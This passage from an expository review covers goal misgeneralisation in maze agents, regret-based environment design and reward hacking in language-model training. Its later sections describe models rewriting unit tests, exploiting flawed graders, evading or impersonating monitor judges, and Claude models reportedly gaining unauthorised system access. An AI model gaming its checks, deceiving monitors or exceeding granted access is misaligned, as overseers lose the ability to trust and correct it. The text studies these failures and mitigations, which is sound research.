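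The explanation is that the network receives the picture as separate grids of red, green and blue values. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the red grid barely detects a green line and goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both objects and may choose the line. Agents trained identically except for the random seed split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. This split accounted for a little over half of the variation in the apparent choice between colour and shape.

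Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was also highly capable. Researchers who train a single agent per condition could easily mistake a chance result like this for an effect of the environment.

### A hundred training histories

Most experiments on misgeneralisation train an agent on one goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents on one or two goals in succession to find out how their whole training history shapes what they pursue. The mazes were 8 by 8 grids in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent saw the whole maze as a picture, earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 at every other step. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

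The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on one object each for 3 million steps. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that trained for another 3 million steps on a red or black object in one of the four shapes. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

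Nothing in training rewarded consistent choices between two objects, so the agents might have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This assumption is demanding because it requires an agent that chooses a ring over a plus 73 per cent of the time, and a plus over a diamond 73 per cent of the time, to choose the ring over the diamond 88 per cent of the time. Leaving out near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs on average. That average also includes 190 agents trained with a distracting object in the maze.

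Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses more than for red things, but there were exceptions to this pattern. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to a known tendency of image-processing networks to rely on it. However, agents in Langosco and colleagues' maze favoured colour, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that result to colour channels, so neither the shape result nor the colour result supports a general rule about what agents learn.

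Early goals persisted after the reward changed. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds, although it was no longer rewarded for either. Early goals could also interfere with later ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

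### Predicting preferences from the history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. Each object has a list $\phi$ of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent, and the chance that the agent reaches it when it is the only object, are

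$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w, \qquad P = \frac{e^{v(\phi)}}{1 + e^{v(\phi)}}$$

The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It describes how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.

To simulate a training stage without a distractor, the method adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase $P + \tau h(P)$, where $P$ is the chance of reaching that stage's goal $\phi_g$. The entropy $h(P)$ is largest when $P$ is one half, so a positive $\tau$ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, which gives

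$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v(\phi_g)}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^{2}}\; S^{T}\phi_g$$

This is the smallest change to $w$ that gives the goal the required value. If the goal already has some value from an earlier stage, the numerator is smaller and the agent learns less.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces the effects of order. It assumes that all values start at zero and that training on one feature doesn't affect the others. The fitted $\tau$ is about 0.70, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.43. Each stage adds the value the goal still needs to reach that level, divided between its two features in proportion to their strengths. In the fitted model, these strengths are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond.

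| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent gives red a value of 0.80, so the value of the red cross has to rise by only another 0.63. The cross shape gets 0.42 of that increase, compared with 0.95 when an agent is trained on the red cross alone. The diamond shape keeps its value of 0.63 because the second stage doesn't update it. Given a diamond and a cross of the same colour, an agent trained on the diamond first chooses the diamond 55 per cent of the time, while one trained on the cross first chooses the cross 63 per cent of the time. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started from zero,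 and the order wouldn't have mattered.

Psychologists call the same pattern in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later played with the light. Brown and Young note that their equations resemble the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning.

The full model has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. The table gives its average error, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions.

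| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is more impressive because the model predicted the choices of agents with two stages fairly well without having any data from them. History clearly matters, since using only the last stage makes the predictions much worse. The order of the stages adds little on average, perhaps partly because the two goals share no feature in 48 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors.

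Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, with one type of network and in one kind of maze. They argue that having many similar histories makes up for the lack of repeated seeds. That is reasonable for the averages but less so for individual agents, such as the one trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied so much by seed. The model also adds up separate values for colour and shape, so it can't represent an agent that favours red crosses but not red things or crosses in general.

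### Goals or habits

Shah and colleagues say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs some task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. These agents have goals by that standard, but they might still have only habits, meaning responses that certain features trigger regardless of the outcome. The difference affects what they would do in new situations. If someone blocks the usual route, an agent with a goal may find a new one, while an agent with only habits can't adapt in this way.

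An agent can have consistent preferences without anticipating an outcome. If crosses attract it strongly, red things less strongly and black things hardly at all, its choices will fit a set of scores whether or not it anticipates reaching anything. Some of the behaviour looks more like habit than pursuit of an outcome, particularly running on through the wall at the end of the level and chasing pictures of keys.

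Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found evidence for both readings inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. This agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps to it. A planner should go by the number of steps, so this looks like attraction to something nearby.

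But the network also contained a representation of the target that guided the agent's route. Mini and colleagues identified 11 of 128 channels in one layer that track where the cheese is. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. This gave only partial control over the agent, and moving the cheese itself worked better. A forum post, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, reports that many channels in the network's last convolutional layer indicate a direction to move. These directions lead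 to the cheese when it is in the region where it was placed during training, and often to the top right corner when it isn't.

Most plausibly, this agent has a general skill for finding routes, and visual features determine where it goes. Other trained agents do more than find routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network builds plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using part of a learned model of how moves change positions, and removes steps that run into obstacles.

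Psychologists use a test called *outcome devaluation* to tell whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by feeding the rat until it is full, and gives it access to the lever again without providing any food. The rat should stop pressing if it was doing so to get food, but carry on if it was acting out of habit. According to the review *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), extensively trained animals often carry on.

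This test wouldn't work on the maze and CoinRun agents as they are, because they have no memory and don't receive their rewards as inputs, so they couldn't detect that a coin had lost its value. The agent that followed its partner between spheres had both, and it kept following while the penalties mounted. Following was therefore not a flexible means of earning reward, though staying close to the partner could still have been a goal in itself. Putting the partner behind a barrier, so that the agent had to walk away from it to reach it, would help show whether it was.

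Passing the devaluation test is not enough to show that an agent plans. Another review, *Predictive representations* (2024), points out that an agent can also pass with a *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which states usually follow from the present one. When food loses its value, such an agent can combine the new value with its old predictions and stop seeking it. A decisive test would therefore change the environment's dynamics as well. Suppose an agent with memory has learned two corridors to a cross. It is then placed halfway along the shorter one and finds that it now leads to a dead end. Back at the usual starting point, an agent that plans towards the cross should take the longer corridor on its first attempt, while one that relies on habit, or on stored predictions it hasn't yet updated for the starting point, should take the shorter one.

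Whichever reading is right, training on more varied levels changes which proxies an agent can retain. It can't remove a proxy that coincides with the reward in every level. For language models, one candidate for such a proxy is reward-seeking, in which the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

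## Algorithms that choose the training environments

If the spread of training levels determines which proxy goals an agent can keep, the choice of levels matters, and there are usually far too many to list. Researchers first built levels by hand. With *domain randomisation*, which goes back at least to Nick Jakobi's 1997 work on evolved robots, they specify only which features can vary, such as the positions of walls, and a program draws random values for each episode. Since 2020 they have also used *unsupervised environment design*, in which an algorithm picks levels based on how the agent is doing.

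Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their motivating example is a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. The developers know that the objects can lie in many positions, but not which arrangements will matter. They therefore specify only the environment's free parameters, here the objects' positions, and let the algorithm choose their values. Each setting $\theta$ of the parameters is one level.

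### Why regret

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in a small grid, and the algorithm can choose among three levels.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Random placement mostly produces rooms with scattered blocks, because blocks seldom line up into corridors by chance. An algorithm that minimises the agent's return picks the walled-in goal, from which nobody can learn anything. One that maximises regret picks the corridor. The agent in turn is trained to make its worst regret as small as possible, which gives the *minimax regret* objective:

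$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \left[ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta) \right]$$

Here $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. The three ways of choosing levels correspond to old rules for deciding under ignorance: Laplace's treats all cases as equally likely, Wald's chooses the option whose worst outcome is best, and Savage's, called minimax regret, minimises the worst regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that if returns fall into two well-separated groups, successes and failures, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy. The other two rules don't guarantee this.

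### PAIRED

Nobody can compute regret directly without knowing the best possible return. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues built in 2020, estimates it with a second agent. It trains three networks together: a designer, the agent of interest (the *protagonist*) and a rival (the *antagonist*). Each round has four steps:

1. The designer starts with an empty grid and places the agent, the goal and then obstacles, one at a time.
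2. Both agents attempt the finished level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The designer and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three networks update.

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.7 and 0.6 and the protagonist's are 0, 0.3 and 0, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the goal is walled in, both agents score 0, so the designer's reward is also 0.

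Maximizing regret also leads the designer to start with easy levels. If $\gamma = 0.99$, an antagonist that goes straight to the goal earns a return of about 0.90 when the goal is ten steps away and about 0.37 when it is a hundred steps away. Among levels where the protagonist fails completely, the easiest one therefore has the highest regret. As the protagonist masters the easy levels, only harder ones still produce high regret, so difficulty rises without a schedule.

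Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists in hand-drawn mazes. The protagonists solved Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and Maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against a return-minimising designer solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five seeds. Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly do as well as they can, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

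### Replaying and editing levels

It turned out that a designer didn't have to learn to build levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) generates levels at random, scores each by how much the agent could still learn from it, and returns to the promising ones. The chance of replaying a level combines its score with the time since the agent last played it:

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}} + \rho\,P_{\text{staleness}}$$

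The staleness term is there because scores go out of date as the agent changes.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced robust PLR, which replaces the score with an estimate of regret. It plays each new random level only to score it, and the agent learns only from replayed levels. In theory, if a share $p$ of training comes from the regret-based selection and the rest from random levels, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within $2(1-p)$ of the lowest possible, for returns between 0 and 1. At $p = 0.5$ the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Training only on replayed levels makes $p = 1$, which lowers the bound to 0.

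Robust PLR did better on the test mazes within 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. PAIRED also failed in a car-racing simulator. Its designer found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones. Training on random tracks produced better drivers than PAIRED did, and robust PLR produced better drivers than random tracks.

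Random search becomes inefficient when good levels are rare. ACCEL, the algorithm in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), starts from empty rooms and makes small changes to levels that already have high regret, such as adding a block or moving the goal. It keeps the changed levels that also have high regret. Agents trained this way solved 53 per cent of mazes much larger than any in training, compared with 25 per cent for robust PLR. The idea of evolving levels came from POET (2019), which evolved obstacle courses together with walking robots. POET produced many specialists, each suited to its own course, whereas ACCEL trains one agent to handle all its levels.

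The choice of levels also changed how the agents behaved. The successful ACCEL agents approximately followed the left-hand wall, and the robust PLR agents followed the right-hand one. High scores in mazes that a wall-follower can solve don't show that these agents had learned to plan a route. On rough terrain, ACCEL's simulated walkers reached about 75 per cent of the best possible score, almost three times the score of the next best method. Walkers trained with the other methods may have learned to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling instead of learning to move forward. Such a walker would look timid to an observer, though it had the same reward function as the walkers that moved forward.

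### Rare levels that separate two goals

Researchers developed these algorithms to make agents more capable, but the algorithms also affect which goal an agent learns. As in the coin example, an agent trained on random levels can still be pursuing a proxy goal when training ends if few levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. If 1 per cent of levels do so and returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. Its regret in those levels can be as high as 1, however, so an algorithm that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing them. If they come to make up half of training, the same agent loses up to 0.5 on average. Once it learns the intended goal, its regret in those levels falls and the algorithm selects others.

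Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this formally. If an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable (the minimax-regret condition), its average return after deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, no matter how common distinguishing levels are there. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each. The agent's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so is its average regret in deployment. Conversely, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible mix of levels must satisfy the minimax-regret condition.

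The theorem holds only if the agent sees the whole level, the distinguishing levels are available in training, and the reward is correct in them. It also assumes that the designer finds the level with the most regret, although the guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far the designer falls short. Getting within 2 per cent of the optimum in the worst level is much harder than doing so on average, so the same $\varepsilon$ is a far stricter standard here than in ordinary training.

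To see how real algorithms compare with the ideal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of 13 by 13 maze, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which ordinary levels put in the top left corner. The proxy is going to the corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, ordinary levels put the cheese and a dish in the same place. The proxy is going to the dish.
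- In *Keys and Chests*, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy is collecting keys for their own sake.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 10 per cent down to 1 in 100,000, then tested the agents on ordinary and distinguishing levels separately. With domain randomisation, agents needed about 10 per cent to do well in the distinguishing levels of *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests*, and about 1 per cent in *Cheese on a Dish*. With fewer, they still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing ones they went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had been enough.

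The regret-based methods generally still worked when the levels were rarer. In *Cheese in the Corner*, every version of robust PLR and ACCEL learned the intended goal at a share of 1 per cent, and some did at lower shares. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze with a separate program. This combination worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested.

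Robust PLR was less reliable when levels that distinguish the two goals were very rare, probably because it found too few of them. By a rough count from the paper's settings, it scored about three million new levels in a maze run. If 1 in 100,000 distinguished the goals, it would have found about 30, enough to fill less than 1% of its 4,096-level list. ACCEL can make more distinguishing levels from the few it finds, because it can create a new level by moving a wall without moving the cheese.

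In *Cheese on a Dish*, training on random levels for 1.5 billion steps gave less protection than most regret-based methods gave in 200 million, although the regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of steps because they also had to score levels. The threshold also depended on how the network's input represented the dish and the cheese. The dish appeared in six layers of the input and the cheese in one. When the dish also had only one layer, even agents trained on random levels were fairly robust, so the rarity of the levels explains only part of the failure.

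The regret-based methods amplify levels that distinguish the goals, so they failed when the training set had none and ACCEL's edits couldn't create one. When edits could move the cheese freely, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even if no starting level distinguished the goals. Replacing regret with low return harmed training. In *Cheese in the Corner*, about 80 per cent of the levels chosen this way were typically impossible to solve, and the agents became incompetent everywhere.

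ACCEL's most worrying failure was in *Keys and Chests*, where it did worse than training on random levels when it had to estimate regret. The estimate was the highest return achieved so far on a level, minus the agent's current average return. Lucky high returns are rare in levels with few chests, so the estimate was probably too low for those levels. ACCEL then filled its list with ordinary levels and edited copies of them.

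### When estimated regret misleads

Accurate estimates take a lot of computation. One method, FARR, trains a new agent to the optimum in every level it evaluates, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is very demanding if learning is slow. Most algorithms use substitutes that take less computation and are based on the agent's own predictions of its return.

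*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates of regret on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task. Neither picked out the levels that the agent could solve sometimes but not always. One gave slightly higher scores to levels the agent solved more often, and the other was so noisy that the agent kept training on levels it had already mastered. The robot sensed only distances to nearby obstacles, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that this was too little information for it to predict its return well. Choosing levels by true regret worked well where it could be computed, so the problem was the estimates.

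Their alternative scores a level by *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. Agents trained on high-scoring levels outperformed agents trained with existing methods in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used the same score.

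Learnability could be worse than regret as a way to choose levels that prevent goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always walks past the cheese to the corner never succeeds in the distinguishing levels, where the cheese is somewhere else. Those levels therefore have zero learnability, just like a maze with no way through, even though their regret is as high as possible. Their learnability would rise above zero only if the mouse sometimes reached the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability for this purpose.

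Choosing levels by regret can stall training when the agent can't see everything, even if the designer knows the regret exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns −1, so the agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, where regret can't exceed 0.9. A designer that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the two T-mazes forever, even after the agent has nothing more to learn from them, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes.

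Beukman and colleagues' remedy fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, then applies minimax regret again to the remaining levels, and repeats this until no levels are left. It clearly outperformed the standard method in environments with a lot of unavoidable regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap. When some information is hidden from the agent, the permitted loss grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and in deployment. If deployment consists of Beukman and colleagues' ordinary mazes, that difference is 1, and the guarantee puts no useful limit on the loss.

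### Open-ended task spaces

All these experiments vary the layout but keep the task the same. XLand, a three-dimensional simulated world from DeepMind, varies the task as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a landscape with objects, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". Hide-and-seek is one of the shortest games to define, since both players' goals need only the relation "see". Each player receives its own goal but not the other players' goals, and earns a reward of 1 for each timestep in which its goal is met.

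The training algorithm generated tasks in response to the agent's performance, which worked much better than choosing them uniformly at random. After playing 700,000 different games, the agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played.

Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any one task. When it didn't know how to satisfy its goal, it moved things around until the goal held and then stopped. It never observed its reward, but it could tell from the goal description when the goal was satisfied. Whatever its own goal was, it sought out other players to see what they were doing. If another player held an object that its goal mentioned, it used a gadget to knock that player out of the game for a few seconds, whatever the other player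 intended. It probably learned to do this because it couldn't see other players' goals and striking first brought more reward on average over many games with rivals, though someone watching a single game might call it suspicious or hostile.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended this world in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They added rules that transform objects. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. Some rules were hidden from the agent, called AdA. It had up to six attempts at each training task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory. This made experimenting worthwhile, because even if a wrong combination ruined one attempt, the agent could use what it learned in the next.

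In tasks it had never seen, AdA tried combinations until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently, adapting about as quickly as practised human players. Its network weights stayed fixed, so all of this learning happened in its memory. The team calls the early phase hypothesis-driven exploration. The environment rewarded this kind of behaviour but wasn't sufficient to produce it, since an ordinary recurrent network trained in the same world didn't adapt.

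AdA's training space held over $10^{40}$ possible tasks, most of them too easy or too hard for it to learn anything from. Two filters were used to select useful tasks. One compared AdA's score with that of a policy that did nothing, and the other was a form of robust PLR. The second filter counted only AdA's last attempt at each task, so it favoured tasks that AdA still did badly on after practice. Both filters strongly improved the results.

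### Generated worlds and tasks written by language models

XLand's designers still had to write down every kind of object, relation and rule. An algorithm can choose only levels that its parameters can express, and Jiang and colleagues warn that agents won't be robust if those levels differ too much from the situations they will face. Generative models loosen this restriction. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, turns a text description into a three-dimensional world that users can move around in, and the company has tested SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, in such worlds. However, agents trained for long enough in a generated world could well exploit its mistakes about physics, as hide-and-seek agents exploited a quirk in a hand-written simulator.

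Language models can also write the tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several systems that extend unsupervised environment design from agents in mazes to language-model agents. AgentGen generates environments, then evolves easier and harder versions of the tasks in them. SEC shifts training between types of problem as the model improves.

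*TRACE* (2026) targets specific weaknesses in the model being trained. It gives a language model a description of a skill, what the model in training currently does wrong, what it should do instead, and sample runs that show the failure. The language model then writes a program that generates scenarios from a random seed, lists the legal actions and calculates the rewards. PAIRED's designer placed blocks but did not set the reward, whereas this program produces both the scenarios and the rewards. A mistake in the reward calculation therefore directly affects training, as it can with the training tasks that companies commission.

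Choosing levels by regret makes a wrong reward more dangerous, because it concentrates training on the levels where the agent misses the most reward. The same focus makes a correct reward more effective. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 when its dust sensor reads zero, and one room in a thousand contains a cloth that can cover the sensor. Cleaning takes 100 steps and covering the sensor takes two, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ their discounted rewards are about 0.37 and 0.98. Under random sampling, a robot that always cleans loses only about 0.0006 on average and may never discover that it can cover the sensor. But in the room with the cloth, its regret under the given reward is 0.61. If the regret estimate is accurate, the algorithm will keep returning the robot to that room until it learns to cover the sensor.

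## Experiments on the training environments of language models

The cleaning robot covers its sensor because its reward depends on the sensor's reading rather than on the amount of dust. Companies that train language models to act as agents have the same problem, because the program that scores the model's work can check only part of what the company wants.

A typical training environment consists of a task described in ordinary language, tools such as a command line and a file editor, a workspace of files, and a grader, which is an automated process that scores the result. For example, the task might be to repair a function that miscounts the days in leap years. The model reads the files, edits the code, runs it and signals that it has finished. The grader then runs unit tests, short programs that compare the function's output with the right answers, and returns a reward of 1 if they all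 pass and 0 if any fail. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward outside the agent, on the grounds that the agent can't change it at will. That assumption fails if the tests that determine the reward are in the model's workspace, where it can edit them as easily as the code.

### How a loophole pays

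A model asked to fix a bug might need fifty steps to find it but only one to rewrite the tests so that they always pass. Whether training reinforces this shortcut depends on how often the model succeeds without it. In a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and one attempt in 16 rewrites the tests. If the other 15 are honest failures, the average is 1/16, and the cheating attempt scores 0.94 above it. If the other 15 are honest successes, the average is 1, and the cheating attempt is not reinforced because it scores no higher than the rest.

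Loopholes therefore matter most in tasks that the model can't yet do. An algorithm that selected tasks by regret would favour these tasks, because the best achievable return is 1 and the model's return is close to 0.

The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, that never finished the race. The agent received a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and as DeepMind (2020) explains, this extra reward changed the optimal policy to circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Unlike the boat, which left its scoring system alone, a model that edits its tests interferes with the reward channel itself, and it can do so only because the workspace allows it.

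### Whether cheating spreads to new tasks

A model that learned a general tendency to look for shortcuts would be more worrying than one that learned a single shortcut in one environment, which is only a nuisance. The evidence on whether models learn this general tendency differs between models.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether the code works, so a gap between the two scores suggests a hack. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change those inputs to cases with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, that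 could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

The researchers expected reinforcement learning to produce hacking in this testbed, but it mostly didn't. They tried many variations on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for hacks, hacking rose very slowly. In the run they show, it rose about five times more slowly than reward. Even this measured increase overstates the hacking, because some flawed graders also passed honest attempts that had bugs.

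The researchers then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, both found about 35 per cent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent and Qwen under 5 per cent. Since the models had similar ability to cheat but differed greatly in how often they did so without being asked, the environment alone doesn't determine whether cheating spreads to new types of exploit. A researcher who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that it hardly spreads.

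*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) finds that skill at finding loopholes transfers strongly between environments. Its environments are systems of rules, some drawn from historical regulations and others fictional or synthetic with planted loopholes. In the historical set, several loopholes interact, and each is closed once discovered, so the model must find others as training continues. The best model trained only on the historical rules found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in the planted sets than models trained on those sets directly, though picking the best of several checkpoints inflates that figure somewhat. One explanation is that the planted sets have few loopholes, so models trained on them soon run out of new things to learn. Because all of these environments rewarded finding loopholes, the result does not show whether the model would use this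 skill on an ordinary task.

The most serious possibility is that cheating on tests spreads to behaviour unrelated to tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that reward hacking spreads to sabotaging research.

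Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and links to early research on how such misalignment arises. Hu and colleagues cite that research for the possibility that reward hacking generalises to autonomous cyberattacks. However, Anthropic presented the research as early work, and inferring the cause of a particular incident from a model organism (a model deliberately trained to have a particular flaw) is a large step.

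### Penalising the cheat, or permitting it

One remedy is a monitor that reads each attempt and deducts reward for cheating, but training then reinforces whatever cheating the monitor misses. If a monitor catches nine hacks in ten but always misses those that alter the test data instead of the tests, the penalty removes the nine and leaves altering the test data as the behaviour that earns the most reward. Hu and colleagues note that a monitor that is useful early in training may fail to detect the hacks that remain later. In the work they cite, models learned to hack too subtly for a judge to detect, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

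Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor's output to determine where the model stores what it learns. When the monitor flags an attempt, the update from that attempt goes only into a designated set of extra parameters, which the researchers delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could prevent both the hacks the monitor had flagged and those it had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. Presumably the missed hacks had come to rely on the same parameters. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

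Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the reward unchanged but tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model may cheat just as often in training, but the reward doesn't reinforce disobedience because the cheating is permitted. Højmark and colleagues describe this as reducing the discrepancy between intended and rewarded behaviour, and report that it partially prevents the cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour. Their sources include MacDiarmid and colleagues' paper.

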